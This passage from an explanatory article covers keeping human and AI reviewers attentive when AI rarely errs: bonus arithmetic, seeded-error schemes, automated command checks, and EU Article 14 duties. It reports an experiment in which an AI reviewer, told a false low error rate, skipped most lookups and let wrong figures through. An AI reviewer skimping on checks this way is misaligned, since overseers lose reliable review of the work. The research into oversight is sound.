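Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it to check. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for every item that turns out right. Checking an item takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents, and it catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a right result by eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $6.25 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be $62.50, and at 0.1% it has to be $625. The employer would pay the bonus on nearly every item, since nearly all of them would be right without a check.

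Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, an organisation might respond by delaying a better AI system, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones.

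Yin and colleagues prove a more general version. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the cost of keeping reviewers at a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes might slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on how many results are correct, the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero. Paying for results on a random sample has the same problem, because nearly all the sampled items are correct too.

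They propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If 2% of items contain a planted error and the employer pays $31.25 for each one caught, the reviewer in the example again has just enough reason to check every item. The bonus costs the employer an average of 50 cents an item, however rare the AI's own errors become.

In Yin and colleagues' version, reviewers have to supply the right answer to earn the bonus. If reviewers only had to approve or reject, they could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so an employer would also need to penalise false alarms.

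The theory assumes that reviewers respond only to money and effort, and that they know the AI's error rate. Yin and colleagues tested their method on simulated workers, using an assumed relationship between effort and accuracy, rather than on real, paid people. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when an AI rarely fails. The English mammogram readers' catch rate held up even though cancers were rare, which is evidence against the strongest form of that claim. But those readers had real patients and yearly reviews of their results, unlike many people who approve AI outputs.

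### Automated checks and AI reviewers

Boredom doesn't affect an automated check, and the one in Claude Code caught 89% of dangerous commands regardless of how late they came. But such a check also makes bad outputs much rarer for the person who reviews what it lets through. If one output in sixty is bad and the check removes 89% of the bad ones, the person sees roughly one bad output in 540. The low-prevalence effect suggests that they would catch a smaller share of the bad outputs they see than they would without the check. The check and the person may also miss the same bad outputs, in which case the formula for two readers applies here too.

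Mitchell and colleagues propose automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, such as whether a file is where it should be. Naito objects to using AI systems to check properties that do require judgement, because those checks need checking too, and a person who relies on them is approving work that nobody has reviewed. Seeded items and audits partly answer this objection because they can show how often the AI's checks fail without anyone repeating all its work.

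An AI reviewer can also choose not to check the facts in front of it. Lijo tested this in October 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short reports written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each report gave three figures for each of three companies, and some had one planted error. The reviewer could look up any figure in the companies' official filings, and a program counted the lookups. Lijo instructed the reviewer to treat each lookup as a loss of three minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of reports contained an error.

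When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At a stated rate of 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, the reviewer checked all nine figures every time. Across all the rates, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews, although even one lookup would have caught about a third of the errors.

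Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of reports contained an error, when in fact 30% did. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the reports. When it had the true rate, no wrong figures remained. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors only because it hadn't looked, not because it had become worse at recognising them.

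Adding a warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures survived in 17.5% of reports with the warning and 22.5% without it, which is not a clear difference in a sample this small.

This was a test of one model by one researcher, with the time trade-offs written into the model's instructions. Had the 3% figure been true, a full check would have taken more time than it saved, and a single lookup would have been only a few minutes better than none, so the reviewer's main mistake was to believe the figure. Each review was also a separate session, so the experiment can't show whether an AI reviewer changes over a long queue. It does show that an AI reviewer's effort can depend on what it is told about the system under review. A developer could require a fixed set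 of lookups whatever the stated error rate, and withhold claims about the system's track record from the reviewer. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection, while warning the reviewer about it did not.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act leaves most of these choices to the companies that build and use AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much or automatically on the system's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

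Being aware of a bias doesn't give a reviewer more time or a better way to check. Article 14 doesn't mention fatigue. It also doesn't mention item order, session length, seeded items or audits, although a company could use any of these to meet the article's general requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

The article explicitly requires a second reader in one case, when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The word "separately" suggests independent judgements, but the article has no rule on whether the second person may see the first one's verdict.

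None of these duties applies yet. An EU amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as for remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A coding agent on a programmer's own computer would normally fall outside Article 14, because it isn't a high-risk system unless someone uses it for a purpose the Act lists.
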